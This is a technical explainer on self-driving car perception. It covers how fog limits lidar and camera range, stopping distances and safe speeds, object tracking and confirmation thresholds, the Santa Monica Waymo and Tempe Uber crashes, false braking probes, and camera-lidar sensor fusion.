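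Fog also scatters light into the camera. Panwar and colleagues model each camera pixel as a mixture of light from the object, which fades with distance, and light scattered by the fog, which increases with distance. A pedestrian at half the visibility distance keeps 22 percent of their contrast. At the official visibility limit, 5 percent remains, so a detection network that needs more contrast than that will lose the pedestrian at a shorter distance.

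Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2aR), where a is the fog's attenuation coefficient and R is the distance to the target. At a distance equal to the visibility, 5 percent of the light survives each crossing, so a lidar echo has 0.25 percent of its strength in clear air. The fog's own echoes can also produce false points close to the sensor. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) applies the same attenuation law to clear-weather recordings to calculate what the lidar would have measured in fog.

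The table below shows this calculation for the UltraPuck. It assumes that the weakest echo the sensor can detect is the one from an 80 percent reflective surface at 200 meters in clear air. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) also uses a lidar's maximum range to estimate the weakest echo it can detect.

| Visibility | Range for an 80% surface | Range for a 10% surface |
|---|---|---|
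| Clear air | 200 m | 71 m |
| 165 m | 64 m | 37 m |
| 100 m | 48 m | 29 m |
| 50 m | 31 m | 21 m |

A stronger laser adds little range in thick fog. Quadrupling the pulse energy would double the range from 200 to 400 meters in clear air, but would extend it only from 31 to 39 meters when visibility is 50 meters.

The table is a rough guide. Water darkens many surfaces, as Li and colleagues point out, which shortens the range further. Visibility is also defined for green light (550 nanometers), so *Adaptive inversion algorithm for 1.5 um visibility lidar* (2017) has to convert its infrared measurements to report visibility. The conversion matters most in haze, whose tiny particles scatter infrared light less than green light. Fog droplets are larger than either wavelength and scatter both about equally.

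Li and colleagues checked the general pattern in a 30-meter fog chamber in France. They filled it with fog until visibility fell to 10 meters, then recorded targets between 5 and 27 meters away as the fog cleared. Distance errors were larger in thicker fog and for targets that were farther away or less reflective. The chamber was too short to test the longer ranges in the table. The equation does not predict the extra lidar points that Smith and colleagues recorded in outdoor fog.

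*Perception Simplex* (2022), which proposes a verifiable collision-avoidance system, argues that a car must know its lidar's current range or it will react too late. Its rule for estimating that range is much more conservative than the equation above. The rule divides the clear-air range by the factor by which the extinction coefficient rises, so range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. If the paper's fog coefficient of 10 is per kilometer, as is usual, visibility is 300 meters. The rule would then cut a 200-meter lidar range to 2 meters, whereas the power equation gives about 85 meters. A car that followed the rule would be safer but could barely move in such fog.

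Radar keeps almost all its range in fog unless water collects on the sensor or the target. Panwar and colleagues left their simulated radar data unchanged.

### Stopping distance and safe speed

A car traveling at speed v covers a distance vt during the delay t before it starts to brake. If it then slows at a constant rate b, it takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/(2b). The total is

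d = vt + v²/(2b)

With a delay of half a second, the stopping distances are:

| Speed | Hard braking on a dry road (6 m/s²) | Moderate braking (4 m/s²) | Slippery road (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 13 m | 18 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 43 m | 60 m | 110 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 90 m | 128 m | 240 m |

At 30 meters per second, a slippery road adds 150 meters to the stopping distance, far more than faster computing could plausibly save. None of the usual sensors measures grip directly, so a car's estimate of the detection range it needs may be wrong even when its actual range is known precisely.

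The delay before braking includes recording the data, detecting the object, choosing a response and building up pressure in the brakes. At 30 meters per second, each tenth of a second adds 3 meters to the stopping distance. If the lidar scans ten times a second and the tracking software waits for three more scans to confirm a faint object, the car travels another 9 meters during the wait.

A planner can also work backward from the distance it can see, D, to the fastest safe speed:

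v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bD)

With 60 meters of clear view, a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is −2 + √484, or 20 meters per second. On a narrow road where another car may be coming the other way, each car has only 30 meters in which to stop, so the safe speed falls to about 13.6 meters per second.

D has to be the distance at which the car can recognize the hardest object it must stop for. With 50 meters of visibility, the UltraPuck's range for a dark surface is about 21 meters, which allows a speed of 11 meters per second (25 mph). If the planner used the 50-meter visibility as D, it would set a speed of 18 meters per second. The car would then detect a dark obstacle at 21 meters, brake, and still hit it at about 15 meters per second (34 mph). A camera or radar might detect the obstacle earlier, but the planner can rely on that only if it has data on how well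 those sensors work in the same fog.

### Heavy trucks

Trucks need a longer detection range than cars because they decelerate more slowly. The US federal standard for air brakes requires most loaded truck tractors to stop from 60 miles per hour within 250 feet, an average deceleration of about 4.7 m/s². At 29 meters per second (65 mph), with a half-second delay, a truck braking at that rate stops in 104 meters. If the road is slippery, or harder braking might make the trailer slide, the truck may manage only 2 m/s² and need 225 meters.

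Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, has advertised a lidar range of more than 450 meters, close to Waymo's figure of up to 500 meters. At 29 meters per second, a truck takes 15 seconds to cover 450 meters, which is enough time to change lanes for a stopped vehicle instead of braking behind it. As with the UltraPuck, the range depends on how reflective the target is. If 450 meters applied to a surface with 80 percent reflectivity, the range for one with 10 percent would be about 160 meters, enough for a truck to stop on a dry road but not on a slippery one.

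Small objects are even harder to detect. A piece of tire 30 centimeters high and 225 meters away spans less than 0.08 degrees vertically. It would be 11 pixels high in an image from the narrow camera in Smith and colleagues' tests, and two or three pixels high in one from the 120-degree camera.

### Hidden road users

A longer-range sensor doesn't help if a parked van blocks the view. The planner can still work out which areas are hidden and account for what might come out of them. A common method is to place an imaginary pedestrian or vehicle at the edge of the hidden area, assume a top speed for it, and calculate everywhere it could be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a speed from which the car could still stop before reaching that zone. As the car moves forward, the hidden area shrinks and the car can speed up.

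Suppose a car passes a row of parked vehicles with 1.5 meters between them and its own path. A pedestrian who walks out at 1.4 meters per second enters the car's path after 1.07 seconds. Call this time T. The front of the car will not hit the pedestrian if the car either stops in time or has already driven past when the pedestrian arrives. One of the two is always possible if the car's stopping distance is no longer than vT, the distance it would cover in that time without braking. This gives a maximum speed of

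v = 2b(T − t)

With hard braking at 6 m/s² and a half-second delay, the limit is 6.9 meters per second, or 15 mph. Driving a 500-meter street at this speed instead of 25 mph takes 28 seconds longer. Moving half a meter farther from the parked vehicles raises the limit to about 25 mph, so a planner can often gain more from changing its position in the lane than from a better sensor. (The pedestrian could still walk into the side of the car, which the formula does not rule out.)

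If the pedestrian runs at 3 meters per second, T is half a second, the same as the car's delay, so the formula gives a speed of zero. A car that assumed a child might run out from behind every parked vehicle could not drive down an ordinary street, so developers have to decide which pedestrian behavior the car should prepare for.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, makes this decision explicit. One of its basic rules is to be careful where visibility is limited. The car must assume that someone hidden may emerge, but no faster than is reasonable for the place. If the person comes out faster and the car responds correctly, the car is not at fault under RSS.

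This makes the rules usable, but RSS defines who is responsible for a crash, and a car can satisfy it and still hit someone. The protection it gives also depends heavily on how fast pedestrians are assumed to move. Walking pace may be a reasonable assumption beside parked cars at midnight but far too slow outside a school in the morning. Assuming a higher speed protects more people but slows the car on every trip, including the great majority on which nobody steps out.

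### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

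The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

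Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy.

According to the stopping-distance equation, a human who braked as hard as the car, at 8 m/s², and hit at 14 mph would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. A computer could plausibly have that advantage. But the comparison also assumes that the human approached at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children.

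If the car had been traveling at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming she appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard after the same delay. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds, which is 17² − 6², or 253, for slowing from 17 to 6 mph and 15², or 225, for stopping from 15 mph. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the NTSB places the crash about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone.

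The car's sensors could not have seen through the Suburban, and if Waymo's account is right, they detected the girl almost as early as they could. The remaining question is how fast the car should have been going before she appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into this on January 28. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system.

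Crash databases can obscure how fast a car was going before it braked. The copy of Waymo's crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) gives the car's speed as 6 mph, which matches the speed at impact. A reader who took this for the speed before braking would conclude that the car had been moving slowly past the queue.

In September 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the crash and had not determined its probable cause. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, detect groups of children and choose their speed near schools, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

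## Deciding whether a detected object is real

Waymo says its car in Santa Monica braked as soon as the girl came into view. Many first detections are much weaker. A few lidar points, a faint radar echo or a box with a low confidence score could be a pedestrian or a patch of spray. Tracking software settles most of these cases by checking whether the object appears again a moment later, about where it should be. Each check takes time, during which the car keeps moving.

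### One cycle of a Kalman filter

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, a method Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter stores an estimate of an object's position and speed, along with the uncertainty of each, and repeats four steps whenever a measurement arrives.

Take a pedestrian 3 meters from the car's path who is walking toward it at 1.4 meters per second. Suppose the track's position is typically off by 8 centimeters and its speed by 0.6 meters per second, that these errors are independent, and that the next measurement comes 0.1 seconds later.

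The filter first predicts that the pedestrian has walked 14 centimeters and is now 2.86 meters from the path. The speed error adds 6 centimeters of uncertainty (0.6 × 0.1), so the prediction is typically off by √(8² + 6²), or 10 centimeters.

It then compares the prediction with the measurement. If the new detection puts the pedestrian at 2.61 meters, the difference, called the innovation, is 25 centimeters. (Unusually large innovations can also be a sign of a faulty sensor.)

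The third step is to weight the two by their uncertainty. The weight on the measurement is

K = P/(P + R)

where P is the square of the prediction's typical error and R is the square of the measurement's. If detections are typically off by 20 centimeters, K is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. The same principle lets a filter give an accurate sensor more weight than a poor one.

Finally, the filter updates the track by moving the position a fifth of the way toward the measurement, to 2.81 meters. The typical position error falls from 10 to 8.9 centimeters. The speed estimate rises from 1.4 to 1.58 meters per second, because a pedestrian who is closer than predicted is probably walking faster.

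People change speed, so engineers add extra uncertainty to each prediction. If they add too little, K, the weight given to each new measurement, shrinks over time and the track lags behind a child who starts to run. Adding too much makes the track follow every noisy measurement, so the estimated speed jumps around.

A full track contains more than an object's position and speed. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, used 11 numbers for each object: its position and velocity in three dimensions, its length, width and height, its heading, and a confidence score. They also tried adding a turning rate and found that it made almost no difference. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) also used 11 numbers, with a turning rate in place of the confidence score.

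Both trackers assume that an object moves at a constant velocity between frames. This simple assumption is still common. *Foundation4D* (2026) uses it to track objects in recorded drives, then runs a second pass that corrects earlier positions using later measurements, which a car on the road does not yet have.

The assumption works poorly when an object brakes hard. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues, 2026) improved on it by including the usual speed at each point of a racetrack in the prediction. When a rival car braked abruptly during an overtake, the estimate of that car's speed was still off by up to 5 meters per second and took about 1.75 seconds to recover.

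### Matching detections to tracks

Before a filter can update, the software has to match detections to tracks. It calculates the distance from each track's predicted position to each detection, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

Suppose two people are walking in single file, and the tracker predicts that they are 10.0 and 10.8 meters along the sidewalk. The new detections are at 10.6 and 11.5 meters. Pairing the closest two first would match the person in front to the detection at 10.6 meters and the person in back to the one at 11.5 meters, for a total distance of 1.7 meters. The Hungarian algorithm minimizes the total distance, so it keeps the two people in order, for a total of 1.3 meters.

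The software also rejects pairs that are too far apart. On KITTI, a public driving dataset, Weng and colleagues set the limit at 1 meter for pedestrians and 6 meters for cyclists. For cars, they required the predicted and detected boxes to overlap by at least 1 percent of their combined volume. When they raised this to 25 percent, missed cars rose from 788 to 1,322 because many correct detections no longer overlapped enough to match. If the limit is too loose, the filter can match one person's track to another person's position, and it will then calculate a speed that is wrong for both.

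Late data can also cause wrong matches. Race cars reach 80 meters per second, at which speed a car travels 8 meters during a 100-millisecond delay. Malvezzi and colleagues therefore return every track to its state when the sensor took the measurement, match the detection against that state, and then reapply the later updates.

### Confirming and deleting tracks

A detection that matches no track may be a new object or a false positive. Trackers usually open a tentative track for it and wait for more matches. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track after at least five matches and half a second. It deletes a tentative track after 0.2 seconds without a match and a confirmed one after 0.5 seconds, so that a track isn't lost when its object is briefly hidden behind another.

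Requiring repeated detections filters out most false detections that appear only intermittently. If clutter produces a detection at a given spot in 10 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, it passes a test requiring three detections in a row only 0.1 percent of the time. But a pedestrian detected in 90 percent of frames passes the same test only 73 percent of the time. Requiring detections in three out of four frames raises this to 95 percent, while clutter still passes less than 0.4 percent of the time.

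Some trackers relax the rule in a similar way. In *ModTrack* (2026), a miss lowers a track's hit count by one instead of resetting it to zero. The baseline tracker in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper on Waymo's public dataset, adds each detection's confidence score to the track's total, up to a maximum of 3, and subtracts 0.3 for each miss, so a track at the maximum would fall to zero after ten misses in a row.

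Weng and colleagues measured the trade-off for cars on KITTI, which has ten frames per second:

| Matched frames required | False positives | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 797 | 693 |
| 3 | 365 | 788 |
| 5 | 278 | 988 |

They chose three, which gave the best overall accuracy. Their accuracy score weights false positives and missed cars equally, which is reasonable for comparing trackers but not for deciding when a car should brake.

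Choosing when to delete a track involves the same compromise. Keeping an unmatched track for two frames instead of one reduced the number of missed cars from 964 to 788. Keeping it for a third frame prevented only 13 more misses and added 138 false positives, probably because tracks of cars that had left the scene lasted longer.

Requiring a detection to appear in three, five or ten frames does not filter out errors that persist. An overhead sign that resembles a stopped car on radar does so in frame after frame, and a pedestrian's radar ghost moves as smoothly as the pedestrian, so both can pass the test.

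### What waiting costs

A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 9 meters while its tracker waits for three more frames. If braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped the car just short of the obstacle without this delay, the car instead hits it at √(2 × 6 × 9), or 10.4 meters per second (23 mph).

Malvezzi and colleagues recorded this delay on a real track. Their car was approaching a stationary car at nearly 60 meters per second and first detected it about 80 meters away. The tracker required several matched detections, which took 150 milliseconds, and by then the gap was 69 meters.

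The new track also started with the wrong speed because the software assumed that an unknown car was going as fast as its own, which is a sensible guess in a race. When the software confirmed the track, it estimated the stationary car's speed at 6.6 meters per second. The estimate did not approach zero until 350 milliseconds after the first detection, when the cars were one second from a collision. Weng and colleagues start new tracks at zero speed, which suits a stopped car but initially underestimates the speed of a moving one.

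### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system, had an operator behind the wheel. According to the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which comes from the car's own data, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

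| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
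| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position gives no speed, so the software treated the woman as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to provide several positions, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. In both cases, it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

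The car probably had enough data to predict the collision. By 3.9 seconds before impact, its lidar had been detecting the pedestrian for 1.3 seconds. At ten readings a second, each off by 20 centimeters, that is long enough to measure a steady walking speed to within about 0.15 meters per second. The car was then 74 meters from the point of impact and traveling at 20 meters per second. Moderate braking after a half-second delay would have stopped it in 60 meters.

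Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but a correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their speed to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

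At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then delayed its response for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began.

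When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if the allowed braking would prevent a collision, not merely make one less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car had already slowed a little for a planned turn. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it recognized the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 17 mph, assuming she kept to the same path and the brakes reached full force immediately. But Uber limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. Removing only the pause before braking would therefore have helped much less than removing both the pause and the limit.

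The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off to avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. However, in track tests by the British organization Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

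The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor oversight of operators. The pause had made an attentive operator essential, and Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier.

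Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also removed the pause and let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. In this simulation, the software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

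Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after removing the pause. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms are easier to avoid than at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

### Braking for nothing

False alarms like those that worried Uber occur on public roads. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected slowdowns in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, a group estimated at 695,000 cars. Drivers reported that their cars slowed for no visible reason while cruise control or a more advanced assistance feature was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, about one for every 27 cars, including 1,182 complaints made directly to NHTSA.

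A car traveling at highway speed typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries. It noted that some of the slowdowns coincided with Tesla's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). It cited the low hazard to drivers and a fall in incidents, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had updated its software in early 2022 to address the problem, which probably accounts for some of the fall, but complaints had also risen and fallen with press coverage. NHTSA said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

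False braking by heavy trucks appears to have done more harm. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes an investigation into about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks that Daimler built for the 2017 to 2022 model years. NHTSA reviewed reports from 347 trucks, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce speed by 5 mph.

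Tesla's cars had about 27 times as many reports per vehicle, but none involved a crash. This may be partly because the Tesla investigation excluded automatic emergency braking, which can brake much harder than cruise control. The two sets of reports also come from different kinds of drivers and reporting systems, so they do not establish how often either vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

The comparison between brake systems on the Daimler trucks is more informative. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same models and years with Wabco's OnGuard system had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that much of the false braking was avoidable. But OnGuard may not be safer, because a system can also reduce false alarms by ignoring more real obstacles.

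In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Daimler for its required false positive rate, its thresholds for each stage of braking, and its receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots real obstacles detected against false alarms as the threshold changes. In May, NHTSA (2026) gave Daimler until July 13 to explain how it had limited false positives during development and to give its own assessment of the alleged defect.

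### Choosing a threshold

Real emergencies are rare, so even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is a real obstacle, and the detector reports 99 percent of real obstacles and 0.1 percent of harmless candidates. Among 10 million candidates, it would report 99 of the 100 real obstacles and about 10,000 harmless candidates, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

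It may still be right to brake for every alarm. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, M is the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and F is the cost of braking for nothing, then braking has the lower expected cost when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1 percent. The alarms in the example are real nearly 1 percent of the time, so braking is the better choice even though it is almost always unnecessary. But F includes rear-end collisions as well as the discomfort of a hard stop. If annoyed drivers switch the system off, F also includes the harm from hitting real obstacles that the system would later have braked for.

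Using more frames can reduce both misses and false alarms. In the earlier example, clutter scored around 0 and pedestrians around 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If one candidate in 100,000 is a pedestrian and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for a single frame is 3.3. At that threshold, the detector misses 90 percent of pedestrians. Averaging independent frames narrows the spread of both sets of scores. The table shows the results with the best threshold for each number of frames.

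| Frames averaged | Travel during the wait at 30 m/s | Pedestrians missed | False alarms per 100,000 candidates | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 90% | 48 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 9 m | 20% | 81 | 1% |
| 9 | 24 m | 1% | 8 | 11% |

With four frames, pedestrians stand out better, so it is worth setting the threshold slightly lower relative to the spread of the scores, which raises false alarms. In practice, successive frames share many errors, so waiting for more frames helps less than it does in the table.

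The best waiting time also depends on distance. A car can wait nine frames to confirm a possible obstacle 200 meters ahead, but not one that is already at the car's stopping distance. A planner can make acting early less disruptive by responding in stages. Easing off the accelerator for a tentative track does little harm if the track is false, so it needs far less evidence than full braking. The Daimler trucks' system, for example, can give a warning, brake partially or brake fully.

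Uber's pause can be seen as a judgment about the same tradeoff between false alarms and misses. If an alert operator will brake for any real hazard, a miss by the software does little harm, and avoiding false alarms is worth a one-second delay. Once the operator looks away, a miss can kill someone, but the software in Tempe used the same rule whether or not the operator was watching.

Weng and colleagues found that the best confidence threshold could change significantly with a different detector or dataset. On KITTI, the tracker's accuracy score peaked when it found 90 percent of the cars, and false positives rose steeply as it approached 95 percent. Fog or a dirty lens can also change the scores a detector gives to real objects and clutter, so a threshold chosen in clear weather may be wrong when the measurements are least reliable.

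## Combining sensors when one is wrong or missing

If fog or dirt makes one sensor's data unreliable, the car may still have another sensor that works. Combining data from several sensors (sensor fusion) can keep detection accurate if the software gives the bad data little weight. Otherwise, the combined result can be worse than the good sensor's data alone.

### Weighting measurements by their errors

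The standard way to combine two measurements of the same quantity is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. If two sensors measure x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its typical error is

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

A Kalman filter's update follows the same rule, with the track's prediction in place of one of the sensors.

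The rule works best when the sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose a camera measures the sideways position of a car 100 meters ahead to within 0.1 meters, but its distance only to within 4 meters. A radar measures the car's distance to within 0.1 meters, but its sideways position only to within 1 meter. The camera then gets 99 percent of the weight for sideways position, and the radar gets nearly all of it for distance. The combined position is typically off by about 0.1 meters in each direction, which neither sensor could achieve alone.

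Suppose two sensors report an object ahead, one at 40 meters and the other at 60 meters, and the software assumes a typical error of 1 meter for each. The formula gives a distance of 50 meters, where there is no object, with a typical error of only 0.7 meters. This could happen if a camera system mistook a small child 40 meters away for an adult 60 meters away. A car traveling at 20 meters per second, with a half-second delay, would brake at 5 m/s² to stop at 50 meters. If the error persisted, the car would hit the child at 10 meters per second (22 mph). Braking at 6.7 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

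The formula's error estimate doesn't depend on how far apart the measurements are. Two measurements with typical errors of 1 meter each should differ by about 1.4 meters, so a 20-meter gap almost certainly means that one is wrong or that there are two objects. Software can check the gap before averaging and, if it is too large, keep both objects and plan for the nearer one. The car will then brake more often for objects that aren't there.

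The formula also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If a clock error shifts both measurements by a meter, the combined estimate is still off by a meter, but its calculated error has shrunk.

A dead sensor is easy to handle because the system can set its weight to zero. Finding a realistic σ for a camera with a wet lens is much harder. A neural network may have no σ unless its designers add one.

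### Raw data, features or object lists

Software can combine sensor data at several stages. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish early, mid-level and late fusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data, for example by adding radar distances to an image as an extra channel. Mid-level fusion uses a separate network to turn each sensor's data into features (learned numerical descriptions), then merges them. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately until near the end, and often merges finished lists of objects.

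Late fusion, which merges the objects each sensor's detector reports, can lose weak evidence. Suppose clutter scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the detection threshold is 2 standard deviations above that average, and a dimly lit pedestrian scores 1.5 with both the camera and the lidar. Neither detector reports the pedestrian, so there is nothing to merge. Averaging the two scores before applying the threshold leaves the pedestrian at 1.5 but reduces the clutter's standard deviation to 0.71, if the scores are independent. The pedestrian is then 2.1 standard deviations above the clutter average and is detected.

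Keeping a separate list of detected objects for each sensor makes it easy to check whether the sensors agree, and a faulty camera can't corrupt the lidar's list. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two sensors find the same objects by running a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras and a 32-line lidar.

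| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 187,544 | 38% | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Pedestrians | 28% | 14% | 21% | 37% |
| Trucks | 47% | 3% | 24% | 26% |
| Traffic cones | 30% | 17% | 14% | 39% |
| Within 10 meters | 71% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Beyond 50 meters | 19% | 4% | 19% | 58% |

Merging the two detectors' lists of objects could find at most 69 percent of the objects, compared with 60 percent for lidar alone. The detectors missed 31 percent of the objects in common, but would have missed only about 21 percent in common if their misses were independent. Small, distant and partly hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect.

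### How researchers score detectors

Most of the experiments below use mean average precision (mAP). Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged as the detection threshold falls and the detector finds more of the real objects. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its center is close enough to the real object's center, and mAP is the mean of the average precision for ten object classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

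The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) is half mAP and half a measure of how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds, including their position, size, heading and speed. (The scores given earlier for BEVFusion with misaligned sensors were NDS, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

In Cao and colleagues' tests, late fusion scored 66.7 mAP, while four networks that merge features scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The lidar detector alone scored 65.5.

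### Merging features on a bird's-eye-view grid

Many networks merge camera and lidar features on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map of the ground around the car. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a meter wide.

Lidar points already have positions in space, so the network can group them into grid cells. A camera image doesn't record distance, so a common method is to estimate the probability of each possible distance for every pixel, then spread the pixel's features along its line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If a pixel has a 70 percent chance of being 40 meters away, the cell at that distance gets the pixel's features multiplied by 0.7. The network then stacks the camera grid on the lidar grid, and further layers combine the two and output boxes around objects.

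BEVFusion works in this way, and it fails without lidar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports 66.9 mAP with both sensors, 56.2 without cameras and 0.0 without lidar. Essl and colleagues measured 66.9, 56.4 and 1.1 in the same three conditions. The camera images were still useful, since a camera-only network that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 32.6.

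Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to "modality dominance". Because lidar gives precise positions, the network can reduce its training errors fastest by relying on lidar features, and it never learns to detect objects well from camera features alone. An empty lidar grid is also unlike anything in the network's training data, so the later layers can produce meaningless output even when the camera grid is intact.

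In some designs, the camera branch also uses lidar to place image features at the right distance. Without lidar input, Zhang and colleagues' own network scored 0.0 when restricted to image features placed this way, and 31.6 with image features placed without lidar.

### Training with sensors removed

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which removes sensors at random during training so that the network has to learn to detect objects from cameras or lidar alone. Zhang and colleagues gave the network both sensors half the time, cameras alone a quarter of the time and lidar alone a quarter of the time. They replaced missing lidar data with an empty point cloud and missing images with black ones.

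For BEVFusion, this raised the score without lidar from 0.0 to 12.1 mAP. But the score fell from 66.9 to 56.1 with both sensors, which is the situation on almost every trip, and from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras.

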